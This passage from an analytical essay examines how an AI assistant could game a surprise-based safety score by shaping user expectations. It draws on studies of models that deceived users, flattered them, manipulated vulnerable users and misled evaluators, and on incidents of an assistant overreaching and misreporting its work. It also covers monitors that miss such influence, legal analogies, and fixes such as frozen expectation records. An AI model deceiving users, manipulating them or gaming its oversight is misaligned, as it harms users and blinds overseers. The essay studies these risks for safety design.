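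In the disk-space example, the announced wipe of the staging server involves a clear incentive and clear harm, and it requires no intent. But the announcement is hardly covert, since the AI tells the user exactly what is about to happen. At most, the user doesn't know that the criterion accepts the wipe because of the message. Some definitions of manipulation require covertness, so they might not include a true announcement. Most experiments on AI influence involve hidden aims or misleading claims, so they are better evidence about false beliefs than about true announcements.

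### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. Williams and colleagues compared the chatbot's behaviour before and after training.

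They used four settings in which users' ratings could reward bad behaviour:

- Users describe a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft, and like replies that encourage it.
- Users want to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. They can't see the failure and tend to react badly if they hear about it.
- Users are unsure whether to try something harmful. If they go ahead, they enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
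- Users ask political questions and like replies that agree with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Most people don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from other details in their backgrounds, without an explicit statement that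 they were gullible.

An assistant trained on surprise scores might similarly learn which users skim their logs, and bury its notices only when writing to them. Averages over all users could hide this. In the 2 per cent experiment, training did not change the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding examples from safety training made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is the closest experimental parallel to expectation-shaping, because the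 chatbot avoided a bad rating by changing what the user wanted.

The experiment is limited because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the third setting is unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten steps, which is closer to slow normalisation, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps.

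A milder version of the problem reached real users the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Its training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case can't show how much the ratings contributed.

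Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Users' approval was a poor check on this model because training had rewarded the model for winning that approval.

Some evidence suggests that real users also reward questionable influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for such harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

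A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. However, the researchers could usually observe only the potential for harm, and they note that the higher ratings might partly reflect a real wish to defer to the AI.

### Training on evaluators' approval

Developers often train models on the judgements of paid evaluators instead of users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the original model is trained to score well on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

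In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Wen and colleagues had 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. For 250 sampled questions per task, the study collected judgements of the model's outputs from before and after RLHF. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

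For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed two easy tests, which imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
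|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved. The last column compares the two versions only on problems that both got wrong, so it shows that the later version was better at making wrong outputs look right. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They put no less effort into judging the later version. They used the full three minutes for both versions' answers, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

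After training, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass all the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code behind this result and concluded that the training was far from ordinary. This weakens what looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't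 given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right, but their scores couldn't depend on whether the passage supported it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference setup with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern didn't return, so the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation for that pattern.

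According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, though their paper doesn't mention it. The re-analysis is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two setups, although they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They don't dispute the general risk, and they say that training on users' ratings has already caused such problems in real products.

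The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, so the experiment still shows what can happen when a model has little chance of being right and its judge can't check the answers. But it is weak evidence about RLHF done properly. A surprise-avoidance criterion resembles the faulty setup more than the corrected one, because the surprise score is calculated without information about whether the user would accept a wipe, much as the reward models scored arguments without access to the passages.

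### How well can current systems influence people?

When instructed to persuade, current AI systems do it very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems, from several companies, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

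| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the policies themselves, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

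Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

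The AI could also change what people did. In a fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would make little difference to a surprise score, because the user's new expectation has to last only until the assistant acts. Limiting message length wouldn't do much to prevent expectation-shaping, since an announcement can be short. Shaping expectations is also easier than changing someone's politics, because in the disk-space example a credence of about 2.8 per cent was enough.

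*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on hidden influence that comes closer to the assistant's situation. It gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help them, a second secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

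In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3 per cent with the second agent and 41.5 per cent with the third. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with each manipulative agent. The neutral agent's figure for these scenarios is 35.8 per cent in the paper's abstract but 28.3 per cent in its results, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though it is large either way.

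The list of tactics made little difference to these rates, which suggests that a hidden aim was enough. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. However, no real money or relationships were at stake, which may have made participants more willing to follow advice.

The evidence for gradual reframing is weaker. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, told AI agents to lead users towards poor decisions, but language models played the users in this study too. Agents that planned ahead often began by agreeing with the user's goal, then stressed its risks and slowly introduced an alternative. The simulated users accepted the agent's recommendation in 15 per cent of scenarios, rising to 36 per cent when the conversation lasted an extra round. They resisted more when agents openly contradicted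 them. A detector based on another language model never or almost never flagged a harmless agent, but it missed 73 per cent of the manipulative ones on average. Scoring manipulation on a scale from 0 to 10 reduced the share missed to 20 per cent. The study came out of a hackathon and had no human participants, so it can suggest what to look for but not how often people would give in.

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade or manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in three countries. It measures a model's *efficacy*, or how much its manipulation changes people's beliefs and behaviour, separately from its *propensity* to use manipulative methods. An assistant could be very effective at manipulating people but rarely try to.

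### Has a system used influence to pass a test of surprise?

A clear case would be an assistant that announces or reframes an action outside its authority, making the action more likely to pass a test of whether it would surprise the user. No system card or incident report seems to describe such a case.

In the GPT-5.6 incidents with the virtual machines and the credentials, Sol overreached without announcing it or doing anything else beforehand to make its actions look normal. The false claim in the research draft came after the work it described, so it could mislead readers about what Sol had done but couldn't change what they had expected. The simulated booking assistant also lied after the event, claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

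The booking assistant came closer to the pattern when it tried to talk users out of travelling, because it did so before they rated it and changed the standard they would use. But it was avoiding a bad rating for a failed task, and no test compared its actions with what users expected. GPT-4o won people's approval by flattering them, but there was no forbidden action for the flattery to excuse.

The lack of a documented case isn't very reassuring, because no developer seems to have said publicly that it trains or restricts an assistant with a score based on the user's credences. Training wouldn't teach an assistant to lower a score that isn't used. The experiments show that training can produce similar behaviour when the judge is easy to exploit, and that a system that tries to influence people can succeed. They can't show how often an assistant would shape real users' expectations without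 being told to.

If an assistant did learn to shape what users expect, current monitoring might miss it. A monitor that reads the assistant's warning before applying OpenAI's severity level 3 may give the action a lower grade, on the grounds that a reasonable user would have anticipated it. The better the assistant is at shaping expectations, the fewer of its actions would be recorded at level 3.

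To tell if the message was a courtesy or an attempt to game the score, an investigator would need to know whether the assistant would still have wiped the server if the message could not have affected its score. An incident report that describes only what happened doesn't contain that information.

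## How has the law dealt with tests that depend on what people expect?

Courts have for decades applied rules that depend on what people expect, and the parties these rules restrain can often influence those expectations. For example, a government can announce that it will watch people, or a company can print a warning. US search law, German contract law and EU data protection law have all had to address how much such notices should count.

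### Surveillance by announcement

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a public phone booth, Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed a two-part test for what counts as a search, and courts have used it since. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. If there was no search, the police don't need a warrant.

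The first part works much like a surprise score, because it doesn't protect someone who already expects the police to listen. In *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment*, Amsterdam (1974) objected that a government could shrink everyone's privacy by announcing on television every half hour that it was placing them all under surveillance. He wanted courts to ask instead whether a practice, if left unregulated, would leave people with less privacy and freedom than a free and open society requires. According to Dripps, in *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment Forty Years Later*, the law has since adopted much, but not all, of this normative approach.

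Amsterdam's objection came up five years later in the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). After a woman in Baltimore was robbed, she got threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, had the phone company record the numbers dialled from his home, which included the victim's. Five of the eight justices who took part held that recording the numbers was not a search, because people don't expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, and such an expectation wouldn't be reasonable if they did.

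In footnote 5, the majority accepted that the test can fail. It imagined the government announcing on national television that police would from now on enter any home without a warrant, and a refugee from a totalitarian country wrongly assuming that American police were listening to his calls. Neither the viewers nor the refugee would expect privacy, but the Supreme Court said that expectations "conditioned" in this way could not determine what the Constitution protects. In such cases "a normative inquiry would be proper", meaning that a court should decide how much privacy people ought to have.

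The refugee expects too little because of what he lived through elsewhere, not because anyone tried to manipulate him. He is much like a user who has come to expect the worst from every tool. The footnote therefore covers expectations that are too low for innocent reasons as well as those a government has deliberately lowered.

The majority didn't explain how to recognise other cases of this kind, and it relied partly on notices as evidence of what people expected. It pointed out that most phone books had a "Consumer Information" page saying that the company could often help to identify unwelcome callers. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, said he lacked the majority's "apparently exhaustive knowledge" of phone books and of how people read them. An expectation model has the same flaw if it treats line 31 of a 40-line plan as something the user has read.

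Marshall also objected that people who know about a risk haven't necessarily chosen it, since they can't avoid this one without giving up the telephone. He argued that under the majority's reasoning, the police could reduce the protection of letters just by announcing that they would open a random sample. He thought courts should consider which risks a person "should be forced to assume in a free and open society".

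In at least one case, *Samson v. California* (2006), the Supreme Court counted notice against the person who received it. The Court upheld a search of a parolee whom the police did not suspect of anything, partly because he had signed a form telling him that such searches could happen. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that "the fact of notice hardly cures the circularity", a passage quoted in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017).

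One remedy is to stop asking what the person actually expected. Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, describes the worry as courts withholding protection because something has improperly lowered people's expectations, and proposes dropping the first part of Harlan's test. Courts also have a second test, from a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this test depends on physical intrusion, although lower courts are unsure what it means. On that reading, an announcement makes no difference, because the police have still attached a tracker to the car. But the test wouldn't have helped Smith, because the recording device was on the phone company's property.

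### How far do public announcements move expectations?

Amsterdam's objection is part of a wider complaint that Harlan's test is circular. What people can reasonably expect depends on what the courts protect, which in turn depends on what people reasonably expect. In 1978, the Supreme Court suggested avoiding this circularity by basing expectations on something outside search law, such as property law or the shared understandings of society. This works only if those understandings don't just follow the courts' latest rulings.

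Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether court rulings change what people expect. In *Riley v. California*, decided on 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was clear, surprising and widely reported, so it should have changed expectations if any ruling could.

A survey firm recruited four separate samples of adult US citizens, weighted to match the census. It questioned 700 people about two weeks before the decision, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 two years later. Participants imagined someone under arrest for either cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered eight searches of the person's phone and eight physical searches, and said whether the person would reasonably expect each search and whether the police would need a warrant for it.

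The table gives the results for phone searches. Higher numbers on the five-point scale mean that people expected more privacy.

| When and whom | Expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | Searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after, everyone | 3.00 | 72% |
| One week after, had heard of the ruling | 3.19 | 77% |
| One week after, had not heard of it | 2.88 | 68% |
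| One year after | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 2.78 | 65% |

The ruling raised expectations by about a fifth of a point, but only among the 40 per cent who said they had heard of it. A year later the effect had disappeared. Views on physical searches didn't change significantly at any stage. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that the circularity is a myth, at least in the medium term, and that courts could use surveys to find out what people expect.

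Another result from the same study is less reassuring for a surprise-avoidance criterion. At the end of the three later surveys, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't heard of the ruling, the expectation of privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67, and the share of searches they thought needed a warrant rose from 67 to 84 per cent. This rise in expectations was four times the rise that the news produced in the public as a whole.

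Kugler and Strahilevitz give this result little weight because people may repeat what a survey has told them. That is a good reason to ignore the result when asking how the news affects the public. But an assistant that announces a wipe is much more like the survey than the news, since it tells the user directly and acts soon afterwards. An expectation model that relies on the user's replies would also count a reply that only repeated the announcement as evidence of what the user expects.

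Learning of a ruling also affected people's views on what ought to happen. Survey participants gave their views on whether a company whose owners had religious objections should be able to leave birth control out of its employees' health insurance. After they learned that the Supreme Court had ruled for such a company, average support rose from 2.70 to 3.13 on a five-point scale. People may defer to a court but not to software, so this doesn't show that an assistant's announcement would make users approve of an action as well as expect it.

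The survey is also limited because it measured responses to *Riley*, which gave people more privacy, whereas Amsterdam worried about announcements that take it away. Kugler and Strahilevitz think people would probably respond in much the same way to a loss of privacy, but they had no ruling of that kind to study.

They also can't rule out a slow change over decades as people get used to new police practices, but they doubt it would be a serious problem, partly because most people never see the searches. An earlier survey found that people still considered police use of bank records and informants highly intrusive many years after courts had approved both. Users see much more of what their assistants do, so they have more chance to get used to it.

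Some expectations did fall during the study for reasons apparently unrelated to *Riley*. Before the ruling, participants gave an average of 4.03 out of 5 when asked if secretly switching on a suspect's laptop camera would violate reasonable expectations of privacy. Two years later, the average was 3.75.

The imagined crime affected what participants thought the arrested person would expect, but not whether they thought the police needed a warrant. Kugler and Strahilevitz suspect that some participants took the question about expectations to be about what the police would bother to do. Like the woman waiting for her friend at the restaurant, participants could treat an expectation as a forecast or as a claim about how someone ought to behave.

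### Surprising clauses and unfair clauses

German contract law has a separate rule for each of the two meanings. Both rules apply to standard terms, which one party writes in advance for many contracts and presents to the other.

Under section 305c of the German Civil Code, a standard term does not become part of a contract if it is so unusual in the circumstances, including the contract's outward appearance, that the other party need not expect it. In 2012, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held under this rule that a fee clause in a form for a basic entry in an online business directory was not part of the contract. Many directories offer such entries free, and the form mentioned the fee so inconspicuously that an average customer would have missed it.

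Under section 307, a standard term is void if it puts the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, contrary to good faith. When in doubt, a court will find such a disadvantage if the term conflicts with the basic ideas of the statutory rule it replaces, or if it restricts essential rights or duties so much that it endangers the purpose of the contract.

Suppose a company that stores photographs has a standard term allowing it to delete all of a customer's photographs whenever it runs short of space. If this term is in the small print under "Payment", it is surprising and does not become part of the contract. The company could fix this by putting the term in bold at the top of the first page and having an employee point it out. The customer would then have to expect it, so section 305c would no longer exclude it. But the term would still defeat the purpose of paying someone to store photographs,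 so a court would very likely find it void under section 307.

Surprise depends on what the customer knew, so a business can prevent it by pointing out a clause. That doesn't make a harsh clause fair, because a customer who has read it can usually only accept it or go elsewhere. Terms that the parties have really negotiated fall outside the rules on standard terms, since the customer had a chance to influence their content. The difference between pointing out a term and negotiating it resembles the difference between telling a user about an action and getting the user's consent to it.

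A notice can have some bearing on fairness. A term can be unfair because it is unclear, and clearer wording removes that fault. In consumer contracts, courts also consider the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, which could include a warning. Courts generally don't use Section 307 to decide whether a clearly stated price is fair.

### Privacy notices and reasonable expectations

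Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, as long as the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. For this test, the regulation's preamble refers to what people can reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data. So an organisation can't rely only on expectations it created after collecting the data.

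The organisation also has to tell people how it uses their data, usually in a privacy notice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests that meeting the legal duties to inform people is not enough in itself to make a use of data reasonably expected. If it were, a company could make any use expected by mentioning it in the notice. The Board does accept that leaving out information can contribute to a person's surprise.

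The Board takes a similar view of common practice. Just because companies in an industry often use a certain kind of data doesn't necessarily mean that people can reasonably expect it. This limits how far a company can change what counts as a reasonable expectation by making a practice common, as well as by announcing it. The Board adopted the guidelines on 8 October 2024 as a draft for public consultation, so a final version may word these points differently, and even final guidelines don't bind the courts.

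In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook users can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the network is free. But users had accepted terms that referred to Meta's data policies, and many of them must have known that the advertisements were personalised. The ruling makes more sense if a reasonable expectation is what people are entitled to expect, which may differ from what they would predict.

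### A second test alongside expectations

All three legal systems use expectations, but each can still reject an action that people have come to expect. Their methods differ, which would matter to a designer who wanted to borrow one. No court seems to have applied any of these rules to an assistant's surprise score, so the comparison is only an analogy.

Suppose again that an assistant announces that it will wipe the staging server, which lowers the surprise score to 1 bit. Under a rule like the *Smith* footnote, a reviewer would ignore the score and ask whether the wipe was acceptable. But the reviewer would do this only after recognising that something had distorted the user's expectations, and that distortion is easy to miss.

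Under a rule like the German one, the wipe has to pass both a surprise test and a separate test of whether it is acceptable. An unacceptable wipe is therefore blocked even if the user was led to expect it and nobody noticed the influence. Severity level 3 in the GPT-5.6 system card instead requires both surprise and an objection, so making the wipe expected could be enough to keep it out of that category.

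Under a balancing rule like the EU's, the user's expectations count alongside the need for the wipe and the damage it would do. An announcement can't decide the outcome by itself, but it might change the result in a close case. An assistant could therefore still benefit from shaping the user's expectations, unless the rule excludes expectations the assistant created.

Unlike a surprise score, any second test needs a standard of what is acceptable. German courts can compare a clause with the statutory rules that would apply without it. An assistant's designer would have to write similar defaults, such as a rule that the assistant may not destroy the only copy of a file. A short list of defaults is still much easier to write than a full account of what the user values.

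### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts usually judge an action after it has happened, when both sides can present evidence. They can undo many of its effects by refusing to enforce an unfair clause or by excluding evidence from an unlawful search. An assistant has to apply its criterion before it acts, perhaps within seconds, and nobody can restore a wiped server that had no backup. Court cases also depend on someone bringing a complaint, and a user may never do so if the assistant has persuaded them that the wipe was routine.

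Public announcements are also easier to resist than private messages. When a government announces surveillance on television, everyone hears the same words, and journalists and opponents can challenge them. An assistant can write to one user privately, choosing the timing and tailoring the message to that person. The simulated chatbot that learned to encourage harmful urges only in gullible users shows how training might produce such targeting.

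The law partly addresses targeting by considering what people in general expect, rather than only the person targeted. Kugler and Strahilevitz would base the test on the views of the median citizen, and note that this leaves the government little to gain by concentrating surveillance on a powerless group. German courts similarly consider mainly what an average customer would expect. A message that only one user has read can't change what the average person expects. Comparing the user with people who never saw the assistant's account relies on the same idea. But an average person may know nothing about the server or what this user has legitimately allowed, so their expectations could be a poor guide to what the assistant should do.

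## Does it help to fix the expectation model before the interaction starts?

A fixed expectation model records what the user expects before the assistant says or does anything, and the assistant's messages never update it. EU data protection law similarly looks back to the time when data was collected. Fixing the model stops the assistant from using its messages to lower its surprise score, but the record may go out of date, omit the strategy that matters or contain expectations that someone had already shaped.

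### Making and using the record

Nobody seems to have published or tested this exact safeguard. It could work as follows:

1. List the strategies the assistant might use, and describe them by the differences the user would care about, such as which machines the assistant would touch and whether anyone could undo the result.
2. Before the assistant speaks, ask the user how likely each strategy is, or estimate this from what similar users have said.
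3. Store the credences on a system that the assistant can't write to.
4. When the assistant proposes an action, have a separate program match it to a strategy on the list and work out the surprise score from the stored credence.

In the disk-space example, nothing the assistant says changes the wipe's credence of 0.002 or its net score of 1.03, so archiving still scores higher, at 4.85.

The assistant shouldn't ask the questions in step 2 itself, because questions can change the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how people form preferences and conclude that asking about a preference already influences it. In one experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were identical. Expectations may be just as sensitive. A user who has to say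 how likely the assistant is to wipe the staging server learns that a wipe is possible. If that raises their estimate from 0.002 to 0.01, the score falls from 9 bits to 6.6, and a 7-bit limit would now allow the wipe, even if the assistant has said nothing to the user. Open questions about what the user expects would reveal less, but somebody would have to turn the answers into probabilities.

Fixing the record takes away the reward for announcing a wipe, but it doesn't increase the penalty for surprise. Under the penalty form, an assistant that values the wipe at more than about 13.8 will still carry it out, and it now has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose it values the wipe at 20. Wiping in silence scores about 11. If it gives a warning and the user stops the wipe with probability r, so that it archives the logs instead, its expected score is 11 − 6.2r, so a warning can only lower its score.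 A hard limit rules out the wipe at any value, but a designer who uses a penalty needs a separate rule requiring warnings.

### Removing the reward that flows through the user

A fixed record cuts the causal path from the assistant's message, through the expectation model, to its reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method for protecting *delicate* parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. Their example is a person's political beliefs. A user's expectations also seem to qualify, since nobody can say what the user's credence in a wipe should be, and one sentence from the assistant can change that credence.

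A path-specific objective calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default behaviour, while everything else responds to what the agent really does. The assistant gets credit for the disk space it frees, but not for any change in what the user expects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. They suggest three ways to choose the default value:

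- simulate what would have happened under a policy the designer trusts
- assume a rule for how the delicate part changes by itself
- hold it at a fixed value

They class a frozen model of a user's preferences under the third option, and a fixed expectation model belongs there as well.

In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as though the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. If a random error makes it push the person in anyway, it then takes the short path, because the objective uses the person's current position each time the agent makes a decision.

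Farquhar and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes without having a motive to cause them. The same flexibility would be a weakness in a surprise-avoidance criterion. Suppose that on Monday the assistant mentions wiping the staging server while answering a question, without trying to influence its score. If the designer refreshes the expectation model before each decision, a wipe on Tuesday may count as half expected. Keeping the original record throughout prevents the assistant from making such remarks to improve its score, and from benefiting when it makes them for other reasons.

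Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated recommender system that Krueger and colleagues had used. All three ways of choosing the default slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But tastes still drifted, even when the system recommended topics at random, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident.

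Users' expectations may not be stable in this sense. If an assistant honestly reports every deletion, its user will get used to deletions, whatever the assistant's motives. The stored credences won't change, but the user may become slower to object to a bad deletion that the criterion has let through.

### Choosing a baseline

Research on *impact measures* has compared several starting points of this kind. An impact measure penalises an agent for disrupting its surroundings, so it needs a baseline that represents the undisturbed world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

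If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent may try to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three measures of change they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a later set of test environments, notes more generally that this baseline counts all natural change as a side effect.

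The baseline can instead be the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have smashed it. Under several of the penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, calls this the offsetting problem and warns that such an agent would reverse its past actions without considering the harm the reversal might do.

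A stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. It passed both tests, but it misses delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen after each step if the agent then stopped acting.

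The same three choices are available for expectations:

| Baseline | What the designer compares the action with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Expectations before the first message | Ignores everything the user learns, from any source |
| No action since the start | Expectations the user would have now if the assistant had stayed silent | Nobody can observe them |
| No action at the latest step | Expectations just before the latest message or action | Monday's announcement makes Friday's wipe expected |

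A score based on a stored record avoids the odd behaviour with the sushi and the vase. An impact penalty depends on the state of the world, so the agent can lower it by changing the world back. The stored-record score depends only on the record and the action, so the assistant gains nothing by keeping the user ignorant or making them forget what it told them. Delayed harm is still a problem, since a stepwise baseline would absorb each of the small deletions that led to the backups.

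The second baseline would let the user's own discoveries count, but someone has to choose the default behaviour. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes that doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Silence can be a poor default for a similar reason. If an assistant normally reports every hour, a user who hears nothing all day may expect something terrible. A better default would be the usual reports with no mention of a wipe.

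### When only the first view counts

A fixed expectation model gives the user's first view priority over every later one. In their paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues analyse an objective that gives initial preferences the same priority and find that it fails in some unexpected ways.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who wants to see nothing else if he believes in them and doesn't want to see them otherwise. If Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences and later has doubts, the system does best by drawing him back in. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Judging by initial preferences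 therefore doesn't remove the system's incentive to change what the user wants. Asking again later may not help, since Bob the believer would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.

These results only partly apply to expectations. The surprise score doesn't reward the assistant for restoring users' initial expectations, so the assistant has no reason to pull anyone back as the system does with Bob. Derek's problem can still arise through V(s), the value the assistant puts on the task. If V(s) measures the user's satisfaction, the assistant may influence the user in order to raise V(s), and a fixed expectation model won't prevent this.

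The danger of relying on an old view also applies here, because an action can pass the check against the record after the user has stopped expecting it. Suppose the developers have recently begun to keep unsaved test results in the cache folder and have asked the assistant not to touch it. Clearing the caches still scores only 3.4 bits, as it did on the first day. Asking the user again has the same limitation as it did with Bob, because a survey of the user's credences after a month of announcements will include the announcements' effect.

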